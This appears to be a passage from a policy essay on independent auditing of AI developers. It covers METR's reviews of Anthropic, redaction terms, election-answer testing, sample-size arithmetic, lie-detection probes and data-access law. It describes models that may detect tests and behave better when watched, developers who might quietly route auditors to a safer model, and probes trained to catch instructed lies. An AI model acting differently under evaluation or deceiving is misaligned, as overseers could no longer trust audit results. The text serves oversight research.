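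In November METR reviewed Anthropic's next report, published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR could also read. Brinsa reports that Anthropic put its central estimate there just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

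Although the numerical difference is tiny, "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds like a clear statement that Anthropic had not reached a particular level, when it privately thought it might have. Without access, METR probably could not have noticed that the public wording was more confident than the private wording.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also disagreed with a more consequential judgement. Anthropic had set a threshold as an early warning about AI-driven research, and METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it. METR did agree that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

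In both reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence or judgement but accepted that the risk was low. It may have been right about the risk. In May it cited its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any important field. But a company can tolerate criticism of its reasoning more easily than a finding that its models are dangerous. The reviews can't show how Anthropic would respond to such a finding, or whether METR would word it as plainly.

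### Better terms and larger redactions

METR's terms have improved. Companies used to require it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval, and METR published its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 under those terms. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, but did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. Sato considered company review reasonable for a report that was not meant to be formal oversight.

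The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve it. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. In the spring, readers had relied on METR to decide which redactions were worth mentioning. By November, METR had an explicit right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

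Yet the November assessment was missing far more important evidence than METR had reported missing in the spring. Deeper access may have been part of the reason, because an evaluator that sees a company's most valuable secrets learns more that the company won't let it publish. Readers now get a better description of what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement on more of the substance.

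METR's access to Anthropic now extends beyond a single assessment. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Amodei had compared embedded evaluators of this kind to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges objects that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The objection about authority is correct, since a bank can't send its supervisors home for writing a critical report. METR's main power is to publish criticism, which it has done several times this year. But according to Bot Mutiny, METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions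 could affect its future access to companies.

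## How much can an auditor find without the lab's help?

An auditor with only an ordinary account can find an AI product's common failures. It will usually miss the rare ones, and it often can't tell why the product failed or whether other users get the same answers. But it can publish its results without the developer's permission, and the developer can't insist on redactions as it could if it had opened its records to the auditor.

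### Testing through ordinary accounts

In the simplest outside audit, the auditor uses the product as a customer would. For *AI and Elections* (2026), States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries questions about American elections in two rounds. In September and October 2025, 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 per cent of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none of 402 answers did.

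The products may well have improved, but the two rounds were not quite the same test. The earlier round covered six states and the later one covered three. On about 2 February, Google also began answering many election questions with only a list of links. Those answers shrank from an average of about 225 words to nine, so at least 79 of the 402 answers made no claims that could be wrong.

States United used a free ChatGPT account, a private browsing session on Google, and a Google account with a history of visiting pages sceptical of elections. It tested the account with that history only from 2 February, while Google was switching back and forth between formats, so it is hard to say whether the history affected the answers. Spot checks suggested that Google still gave written summaries for questions on other subjects. When the group asked Google's AI about the change, the reply mentioned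 improving accuracy and making search more profitable, but a chatbot's explanation of its owner's business decisions is weak evidence.

### Repeating the same test

An auditor who had tested Google only in January would have missed the change. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) therefore argues for systems that put the same questions to chatbots every day or week and keep the answers. Nobody can later collect the answers a chatbot would have given last month.

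Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, queries language models about hundreds of topics every week. Its early results suggest that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began refusing more questions about Israel in August 2025. A month later, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, and its refusal rate returned to normal a week afterwards. OpenAI might have changed a policy both times, but Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that their data can't prove the cause.

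Sudden jumps can also happen by chance. Suppose a project tracks 300 topics and raises an alarm when a topic's refusal rate changes by an amount that chance would produce only once in 1,000 weeks. It would still get about 16 false alarms a year (300 × 52 ÷ 1,000). Repeating the questions a few days later would rule out most of them.

Outsiders can do this kind of monitoring on a large scale. During the 2024 US election campaign, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked a dozen models 12,000 questions almost daily. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time.

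A fixed test becomes less useful if the developer learns the questions, because the developer can then improve the model's answers to those questions without improving its other answers. The auditor can reduce this problem by keeping some questions secret and regularly replacing others, though each replacement makes it harder to compare results from month to month.

### Conversations donated by users

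Many chatbots now remember a user's job, preferences and earlier conversations, but new test accounts have no such history. Another group at MIT is studying how election answers vary between users. Its members told Hsu that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

To find out what real people see, an auditor can ask users to export and donate their conversations. A donated conversation can show how a problem developed over several weeks, which a tester would struggle to reproduce. But Metaxa and Engler describe efforts so far to record and save conversations as isolated and limited in time.

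Donations are much less useful for estimating how often something happens, because users decide whether to donate. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice to one user in 1,000. If those users are angry and ten times as likely as others to donate, about one donor in 100 will have received harmful advice. If they are embarrassed and only a tenth as likely to donate, the figure will be about one in 10,000. The auditor couldn't tell from the donations alone which was the case.

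### A dispute over voting information

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to put common voter questions to seven AI products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the firm had analysed 151,872 answers by late October. In a sample from that month, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were out of date or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

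On voting questions, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four, and ChatGPT one time in ten. The testers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so these are questions people really ask, although people may phrase them differently to a chatbot than to a search engine.

According to a November NPR report, Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface.

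A developer interface lets a program send a model thousands of questions automatically, so it suits large tests. But it may leave out instructions and filters that the company adds to its own chatbot. In January 2024, about 50 experts judged five models' answers to election questions. The organisers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that the developer interfaces they had used did not always give the same answers as the chatbot websites.

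Another test seems at first to support the nonprofit. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about voting in ten states. In English, 89 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers were accurate and complete, compared with 64 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered 150 ordinary English questions, so chance would typically move these figures by no more than 5 to 8 percentage points. That is too little to explain the 25-point gap, but it could easily explain the order of the four weakest models, which scored between 61 and 66 per cent.

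However, de la Fuente and colleagues also used developer interfaces for every company except Meta, and warn that consumer products may have election safeguards that the interfaces lack. Their result therefore can't settle whether the interface was to blame. They also marked down correct answers that left out something a voter needed, so the 36 per cent of Sonnet's answers that fell short were not all wrong.

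The strength of the nonprofit's reply to Anthropic depends on how many questions it tested on the website. If it had found 10 errors in 30 answers there, the true error rate could plausibly be from 19 to 51 per cent, so safeguards could still be preventing many errors. If it had found 100 errors in 300 answers, the range would be 28 to 39 per cent, and Anthropic's objection would be much weaker.

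Results from the developer interface would still be useful if some safeguards were inactive, because other companies build products on the same interface. The results would describe those products better than they would describe Anthropic's own chatbot. But only Anthropic knows exactly which safeguards were active, so if it objected that some were inactive, outsiders couldn't check directly. Anthropic could publish its website's answers to the same questions, but readers would then be relying on a company's test of its own product.

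An auditor sometimes wants the safeguards switched off to test what a model could do if misused. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that the commercial product's safeguards can hide the model's abilities in such tests, and that limits on the number of queries may prevent statistically significant results. An auditor checking the answers voters get should test with the safeguards on, but the query limits are a problem for both kinds of test.

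### How many conversations does it take?

An auditor who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100 conversations needs about 300 of them. For any other rate p, the chance of missing the behaviour in all n conversations must likewise fall to 5 per cent, assuming that the conversations are independent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. An auditor therefore needs about 300,000 conversations to find a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000.

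An auditor who sees a behaviour once learns that it can happen, but learns little about how often. To estimate its rate to within about 20 per cent of the true value, the auditor needs to see it roughly 100 times.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Time to read them, at two minutes each | Conversations to estimate the rate to within about 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
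| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 hours | 10 million |

Reading 300,000 conversations would take one person more than five years. Software can do much of the reading, but someone still has to check that it detects the behaviour the auditor is looking for. If users of a popular product hold 100 million conversations a day, a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations happens 1,000 times a day.

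By the same formula, if an auditor sees no failures in n independent conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For the 402 answers without an error in the second States United test, that would be about 0.75 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater, because many of those answers were only links and the group asked the same few questions repeatedly.

Most large tests repeat questions, which limits the failures they can find. Gardner expected the final set of voting answers to exceed 300,000, but those answers cover seven products and the testers asked each question many times, so the set could still miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. If an error appears only when a voter mentions having recently moved house, and none of the questions mention that, the error won't show up however often the testers repeat them.

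Auditors can find a rare harm with far fewer conversations if they know where to look. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 mentions self-harm, and the chatbot responds dangerously in one in 100 of those. The overall rate is one in 100,000, but an auditor who writes realistic conversations about self-harm needs only about 300 of them to be likely to find a dangerous response. This works only for dangers that people already suspect. An auditor would probably not think to test for a failure that occurs only when a user has talked to the chatbot every night for a month about the same relative.

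Usage logs help with both difficulties. They include situations no tester imagined, and they are large enough to contain rare events. Ten million logged conversations would contain about 100 cases of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Suppose an auditor's software catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless conversations. The auditor would have to read about 10,000 conversations to find the 90 real cases, which would take one person about two months. Without logs, the auditor would have to hold millions of conversations itself to produce as many cases.

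Logs also show how common each kind of conversation is, which testing can't reveal. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* ranks politics and public record 66th of 189 topics by its share of all Claude conversations, level with home furnishing. An outsider could measure how often Claude gets a voting question wrong, but would need a figure like this to estimate how many people receive a wrong answer.

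### Can more data replace deeper access?

The public has only black-box access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether extra queries or computing power could make up for this limit. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's work and measured how well the probes did with different resources.

To vary access, they first gave the probe only the model's answer, then added numbers showing the model's confidence. Finally, they added the model's hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations, starting with the layer nearest the output. They varied data by changing the number of queries, and computing power by changing the number of parameters in the probe. Computing power here means the sophistication of the auditor's own tool, not the computation needed to run the audited model.

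| | Measuring unfairness | Spotting substituted answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four large language models |
| Queries | From 4 up to 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Could data or computing power replace access? | Mostly | No | Partly |

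In the fairness task, the probe estimated how differently a classifier, a model that sorts cases into two categories, treated two groups. If a lender's model approved 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the gap would be 0.15. Larger probes reduced the average error in the estimate by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, seeing only the answers was nearly as good as seeing inside the model. This is expected because the gap is a difference between averages of the answers.

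The opposite was true of spotting substituted answers, where a dishonest developer received a query but returned the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues made the substitution hard to spot by choosing a similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

The probe's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen substituted answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Probes with access only to the answers scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe also had access to the model's confidence, by another 0.06 with the hidden layer nearest the output, and by 0.05 with the one nearest the input. With some of this extra access, more queries helped, but they made little difference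 beyond about 100 per model.

The lie-detection task used four models whose weights anyone can download: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right.

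With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, they scored 0.92, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98. Further layers added 0.01 or less each, which suggests that an auditor could sometimes ask a developer for much less than full access. Mistral was an exception, because its scores kept improving with deeper layers and extra data could make up for missing layers.

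These high scores applied only to the kind of lie that the probes were trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds, such as a model falsely denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful aim, the average score with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Extra data often made the probes slightly worse at recognising new kinds of lie, probably because they had learned the peculiarities of the old ones. An auditor of a live product won't know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to how well the probes would work.

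Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features and artificial data, so their results are weak evidence about a product like ChatGPT. The language models were realistic in size, but the lies came from a benchmark. All the probes learned from correctly labelled examples, and a real auditor may have few of those. Some of the charts show the best of 64 runs, which an auditor couldn't pick out without knowing the right answers. But a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

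"Data" in these experiments meant queries and transcripts. Goyal and colleagues leave deployment logs for future work. Their results are good evidence that the value of access depends on what the auditor wants to know, but we can't tell from them how much access any particular audit needs.

A developer can also grant deep access in one respect and very little in another. The outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face read the agents' reasoning, which the public could not have done. But Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and couldn't query the main model involved, whereas a tester with a paid account can ask follow-up questions of the model they are testing.

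### Do auditors and users get the same product?

A company could identify auditors' accounts by name, payment details or heavy repetitive use, and send their questions to a more careful version of its model than other users get. A model may also detect signs of a test and behave better as a result, even if nobody at the company intended it. In either case, the auditor would publish accurate results about behaviour that ordinary users don't see.

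Auditors can make this harder by using accounts that look like any other customer's, although they may need legal protection if that breaks the company's terms of use. They can also compare their results with conversations that users have donated on the same subjects. A large difference would be a reason to look further, but it would not prove deception, because real users write differently from auditors and have longer histories.

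A more direct check is to send the same questions by two routes and compare the answers. An auditor might use the website and the developer interface, or a known test account and an ordinary one. If the true error rates were 33 per cent by one route and 25 per cent by the other, the auditor would need about 500 independent questions on each route for an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Even after finding one, the auditor wouldn't know whether the cause was a different model, a different set of instructions or a filter.

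Researchers are also working on ways for a company to prove which model produced an answer without handing the model over. One approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The company publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights that in practice no other set of weights would match. It then sends each answer with a proof that the model behind that code produced the answer from the user's question. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights.

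Another way is to use a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that can sign a record of which program it ran. The developer then can't secretly substitute another program. The auditor doesn't have to take the developer's word for this, but does have to trust the chip's maker.

Neither method is ready for routine use on large models. Charnock and colleagues discuss both as ways to give evaluators deeper access without exposing company secrets. They conclude that the tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before companies can use them reliably at scale.

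A proof about the weights would also leave out much of what users experience. Metaxa and Engler point out that companies embed their models in larger systems, with filters that can change or block inputs and outputs. Anthropic and the voting testers were arguing about such safeguards, so proving that both routes used the same weights would not have settled their dispute. The proof would have to cover the instructions and filters too.

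Even a complete proof attached to an auditor's answer would show only what the auditor received. To show that the public got the same product, the company would also have to attach proofs to the answers ordinary users receive, so that users or auditors could check a random sample against the same published code.

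## What should an access and data-sharing agreement guarantee?

An access agreement should let the auditor choose its own questions, publish without the developer's approval and keep its access after a critical report. It should also require the developer to preserve the evidence so that a second team can check it. Medical research reasonably supports registering plans in advance and sharing data with a second team. The evidence for the other terms is mostly a few well-documented disputes, because nobody has compared AI audits done under different contracts.

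### AEF-1's four conditions

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations by outsiders. The conditions concern access, resources, analytic autonomy and methodological transparency, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026).

The evaluator must at least be able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally can inspect its internals too. A developer that ran a fixed list of prompts and handed over the answers would presumably not meet this requirement, because the evaluator couldn't follow up on an odd reply. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, and enough time to be thorough.

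Analytic autonomy means the evaluator decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. Methodological transparency means explaining those methods to readers.

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. An evaluation could meet every condition even if the developer cut off the evaluator's access the next day, so the standard is less useful for monitoring a product over several years. Adan and colleagues looked at eight evaluations with an African evaluator and found that none documented all the conditions. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. For now, AEF-1 probably works better as a checklist for negotiating a contract than as a way of telling good audits from bad ones.

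### METR's terms

METR's own terms, set out in an October 2026 statement of its approach to risk assessment, are more specific about what happens to the report.

Anthropic can't veto METR's publication, Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Anthropic may redact any non-public information, but METR may tell readers that Anthropic redacted material and whether the findings depended on it.

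"Any non-public information" is very broad, since almost everything an auditor learns through deep access is non-public. The terms stop a developer from removing evidence secretly, but they don't limit how much it removes. The right to describe a redaction also has limits. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

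METR's older contracts were weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic redact any part of it or veto it altogether. Anthropic did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusions.

That is mildly reassuring, but if Anthropic had vetoed a different review, readers would probably never have heard of it. A right to publish therefore protects readers even if the company never intended to use its veto.

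OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research instead places a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, and the team will publish two reports. These terms come from Apollo's summary, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI signed the agreement in November 2026, along with agreements with METR, Goodfire and the research group Transluce.

| | METR's older terms with Anthropic | METR's terms since October 2026 | Apollo's terms with OpenAI |
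|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer block the report? | Yes | No | Apollo says it will publish two reports |
| What can the developer redact? | Any part of it | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What can readers learn about redactions? | METR reported that there were none | Whether the developer made any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect Apollo's conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

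Apollo's terms are better than METR's in one respect, because they rule out a bad reason for redacting. But a developer could still remove an embarrassing finding that also contained something confidential, and Apollo might be unable to prove which reason mattered. An agreement could let a third person, trusted by both sides, read a disputed passage and decide whether the developer may remove it. Listing the kinds of information the developer may remove would also reduce disputes.

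Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI when an employee is mistaken or guessing, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to surprise it. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which should discourage refusals.

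### Control over the test and control over what it runs on

The right to design a test is of little use to an auditor who can't run it. Adan and colleagues distinguish between design authority (the power to decide what to test and how to score it) and infrastructure authority (control over the computing power, data, funding and model access needed to run the test).

| | Evaluator controls the resources | Someone else controls the resources |
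|---|---|---|
| Evaluator designs the test | Can run the test and repeat it | May be unable to run or repeat its own test |
| Someone else designs the test | Runs other people's tests | Supplies data or labour for other people's tests |

They used this distinction to study twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They rated only two as highly independent, and in both the African teams controlled the design and the resources. One was a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, funded by a foundation grant. The other was SAfriSenti, a South African project on detecting sentiment in text, which used university hardware and volunteers.

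On three other projects, African researchers designed the tests but depended on resources that others could withdraw, and Adan and colleagues rated their independence as partial. One of these projects, a language benchmark called IrokoBench, relied on credits from five short-term sources, each requiring a separate application.

Twelve projects are too few to establish a general rule. Adan and colleagues also acknowledge that the pattern partly follows from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Distinguishing the two kinds of authority is still useful because they need different contract terms.

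An institute can write test tasks without running them or supplying the scoring tools, as Kenya's AI safety institute did in a joint test of AI agents in July 2025. It wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the institutes leading the exercise ran them and supplied the scoring tools. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but the published record gives no sign that they could rerun the tests or change the scoring. It also doesn't show whether Kenya wanted to.

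METR has a similar problem with closed models. Its website lists 15 evaluations published between March 2023 and September 2026, and METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could download, so METR could run them whenever it liked and nobody could revoke its access.

A contract can partly secure this for an auditor of a closed model. For example, the developer could promise to keep the audited version available for two years, with a query allowance that it can't reduce. The developer could still break the promise, but it would then be in breach of contract, which it wouldn't be if it had granted access only as a favour.

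### Scope and registered plans

A developer can let an auditor choose its own methods and still limit the audit to a convenient subject. METR's agreement with OpenAI lets METR set its own priorities and decide which experiments to run, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. That run is a sensible place to look for misbehaviour, but METR would apparently need OpenAI's consent to follow evidence to a different one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own metrics and adjust the scope as problems emerge.

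The more freedom an auditor has, the easier it is to drop a question after seeing the answer. Medical researchers limit this by publicly registering a trial's main outcome before they start.

In a 2015 paper in *PLOS ONE*, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials on preventing or treating heart disease, all funded by America's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, after the registry ClinicalTrials.gov had opened, only two (8 per cent) did.

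Twelve of the 25 later trials still reported a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, many of those trials could have looked like successes.

Registration may not explain the whole drop. Standard treatment for heart disease had improved a great deal, so new treatments had less room to do better. Reporting standards were changing in the same years, and 55 trials is a small sample. A public body funded all the trials, and those with industry co-sponsors were no more likely to find a benefit, so the comparison isn't direct evidence about funding bias. It suggests that having to commit in advance also helps researchers who have no product to sell.

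The antidepressant trials described earlier, in which the sponsorship effect shrank after journals began to require registration, are better evidence on sponsorship.

For an AI audit, the registered plan could list the behaviours to test, the number of conversations for each and the highest failure rate that would count as a pass. It would also let readers spot a cancelled check, like the one Anthropic dropped partway through METR's assessment, even if the auditor didn't mention the cancellation.

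If the auditor published its plan before the audit, the developer could prepare for the test. The auditor could instead publish a code calculated from the plan, like the one that can identify a model's weights. After the audit, it would publish the plan itself, and readers could check that it matches the code.

The auditor should still be free to investigate something unexpected, but it would have to label that work as exploratory so that readers know it chose the question after seeing some of the data.

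### Continued access after criticism

METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May, and Anthropic did not cut off METR's access. METR then published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October and November.

This is encouraging, but it is one company's response to criticism that did not go as far as calling its models dangerous. METR is also the best-known evaluator in the field, so dropping it would have attracted attention, whereas a developer could replace a small university team without anyone noticing.

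OpenAI's pilot with Apollo won't settle the question either, because it lasts only four months. If Apollo wrote a very critical final report, OpenAI could decline to sign another agreement without breaking this one.

Adan and colleagues recommend multi-year written terms on the length and renewal of access. The contract could also let the developer end the audit early only for listed reasons, such as a security breach, and let the auditor announce the ending and publish its findings so far. Coca-Cola's right to end a study on 15 days' notice without giving a reason is an example of what to avoid.

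Developers need some power to suspend access quickly. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. If they had reached an unreleased model, its developer would reasonably have wanted to cut the connection that day. An agreement could allow this but require the developer to restore access once the auditor had fixed the fault. An outsider could settle any disagreement between the two.

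### Legal protection for good-faith testing

An auditor without a contract needs protection too, because normal testing can look like abuse. Someone checking whether a chatbot gives instructions for making a weapon has to ask for them, probably many times and disguising the request in different ways. The developer may close the auditor's account, and might even sue.

Social media companies have both cut off researchers' access and sued them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts from volunteers' browsers. Facebook cited users' privacy and its obligations to the Federal Trade Commission, but a senior official at the commission replied that Facebook's settlement with the agency did not prevent good-faith research. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a small nonprofit, over its research on hate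 speech. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, but by then the nonprofit had faced months of legal costs.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish testers who follow certain rules. For AI, it would need to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, because an auditor whose account is closed can't test the product, even if it wins in court. The rules might require testers to report dangerous flaws privately before publishing them, avoid other people's data and stop once they have shown that a flaw exists.

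Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours but want them to depend on the auditor following established best practice, so that a careless tester remains liable for any damage they cause. This seems right, provided the developer doesn't decide who qualifies, because it could then find that a critic broke the rules. A voluntary safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so testers at risk of prosecution or a lawsuit from someone else would need protection in law.

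### A second team

The most useful medical example of an independent check on company data involves Infuse, Medtronic's bone-growth product. Surgeons used it to help vertebrae grow together after spinal surgery. Company-sponsored trials had reported almost no complications. In 2011 the surgeon Eugene Carragee and colleagues argued that the true complication rate was far higher, and the US Senate began asking questions.

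Medtronic gave Yale University its trial data, including individual patient records, and about $2.5 million for the work. Yale chose two research teams, one at the University of York in England and one at Oregon Health & Science University. The teams analysed the data separately and published their results together in 2013.

Both found that Infuse worked about as well as a graft of the patient's own bone, with little or no clear advantage for patients. The Oregon team also concluded that early journal articles had misrepresented the product's benefits and harms.

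Their estimates for cancer differed more. York estimated that patients given Infuse were about twice as likely to develop it (risk ratio 1.98), but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 4.54, so there may have been no difference. Oregon's estimate after two years was 3.45 (confidence interval 1.98 to 6.00). Cancer was rare in both groups, so different decisions about which trials and cases to include could easily change the estimate.

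If only one of these teams had done the analysis, readers would have seen either a clear warning about cancer or an inconclusive result, without learning that the answer depended on the analysts' choices. This is a good reason to appoint a second team even if everyone trusts the first.

The case has limits. Medtronic had designed the trials and collected the data, so neither team could find harms that nobody had recorded. The company also opened its files after a scandal, when it had less to lose from doing so than most companies would.

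A second AI audit team would need the saved model, the first auditor's exact method, the scoring code and the original transcripts. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said access to the model alone is not enough, and that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

The second team could regrade a random sample instead of repeating the whole audit. Suppose the first auditor graded 10,000 conversations and found a failure rate of 2 per cent. Regrading 500 of them would take a twentieth of the original reading time, and the second team would expect to find about 10 failures. If it found 25, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, and the first auditor would have to justify its grading. Regrading would not reveal a biased choice of questions, so the second team should also be free to write some of its own.

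### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

European law already gives some researchers a right to data that platforms can't simply refuse to share. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, these researchers can apply for non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the European Union, such as threats to elections or public health. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025.

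Researchers apply to a national regulator rather than to the platform. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. Researchers at a university or research nonprofit could qualify, but those at an ordinary commercial audit firm probably could not.

Once the regulator approves a request, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it lacks the data or if handing the data over might seriously endanger its security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. The Meta election researchers had no one to appeal to when the company turned down a request.

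Article 40 also covers data that is already public, but a legal right to access still needs enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The law covers AI chatbots only in part. It applies to services that the Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. AI features inside a designated service, such as the summaries in Google Search, are plausibly covered. A separate chatbot is covered only once the Commission designates it, and it is debatable whether a chatbot is a search engine, a platform or neither.

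ChatGPT's size is unlikely to prevent its designation, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of its search feature for the six months to September 2025. But designating that feature as a search engine might give auditors access to data on how ChatGPT finds news without covering conversations in which a user talks about self-harm and ChatGPT doesn't search for anything. Until the law clearly covers such conversations, auditors who want to study them will usually need the developer's consent.

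### Sharing records without handing them over

A secure data room lets auditors work on sensitive records without taking them away. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

The main drawback of the room is that the auditor can't take its evidence away. The developer could agree to keep a frozen copy for several years, while the auditor keeps a code calculated from the files, as with a sealed plan. A second team could then use the code to confirm that it had the same records. If the developer runs the room, it can see which records the auditor searches for and work out what the auditor suspects. A university or another outside host could run the room instead.

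Usage summaries reveal less about individuals than the conversations themselves do. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system in which a language model summarises conversations, groups similar ones and leaves out groups too small to protect privacy. With such a system, an auditor can learn what people use a product for without reading anyone's messages.

But the rule that protects privacy can also hide rare harms. If the summary covers a million conversations and drops any group with fewer than 50, it would omit a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, because that harm would appear only about ten times. The auditor should therefore be able to define its own categories and read a sample of the relevant conversations with identifying details removed. It should also receive the total numbers of conversations and users, so it can check for gaps like the one in Facebook's data on shared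 links.

Sometimes the auditor needs to keep its test questions hidden from the developer. This is difficult because the developer's computers normally have to process a question to answer it.

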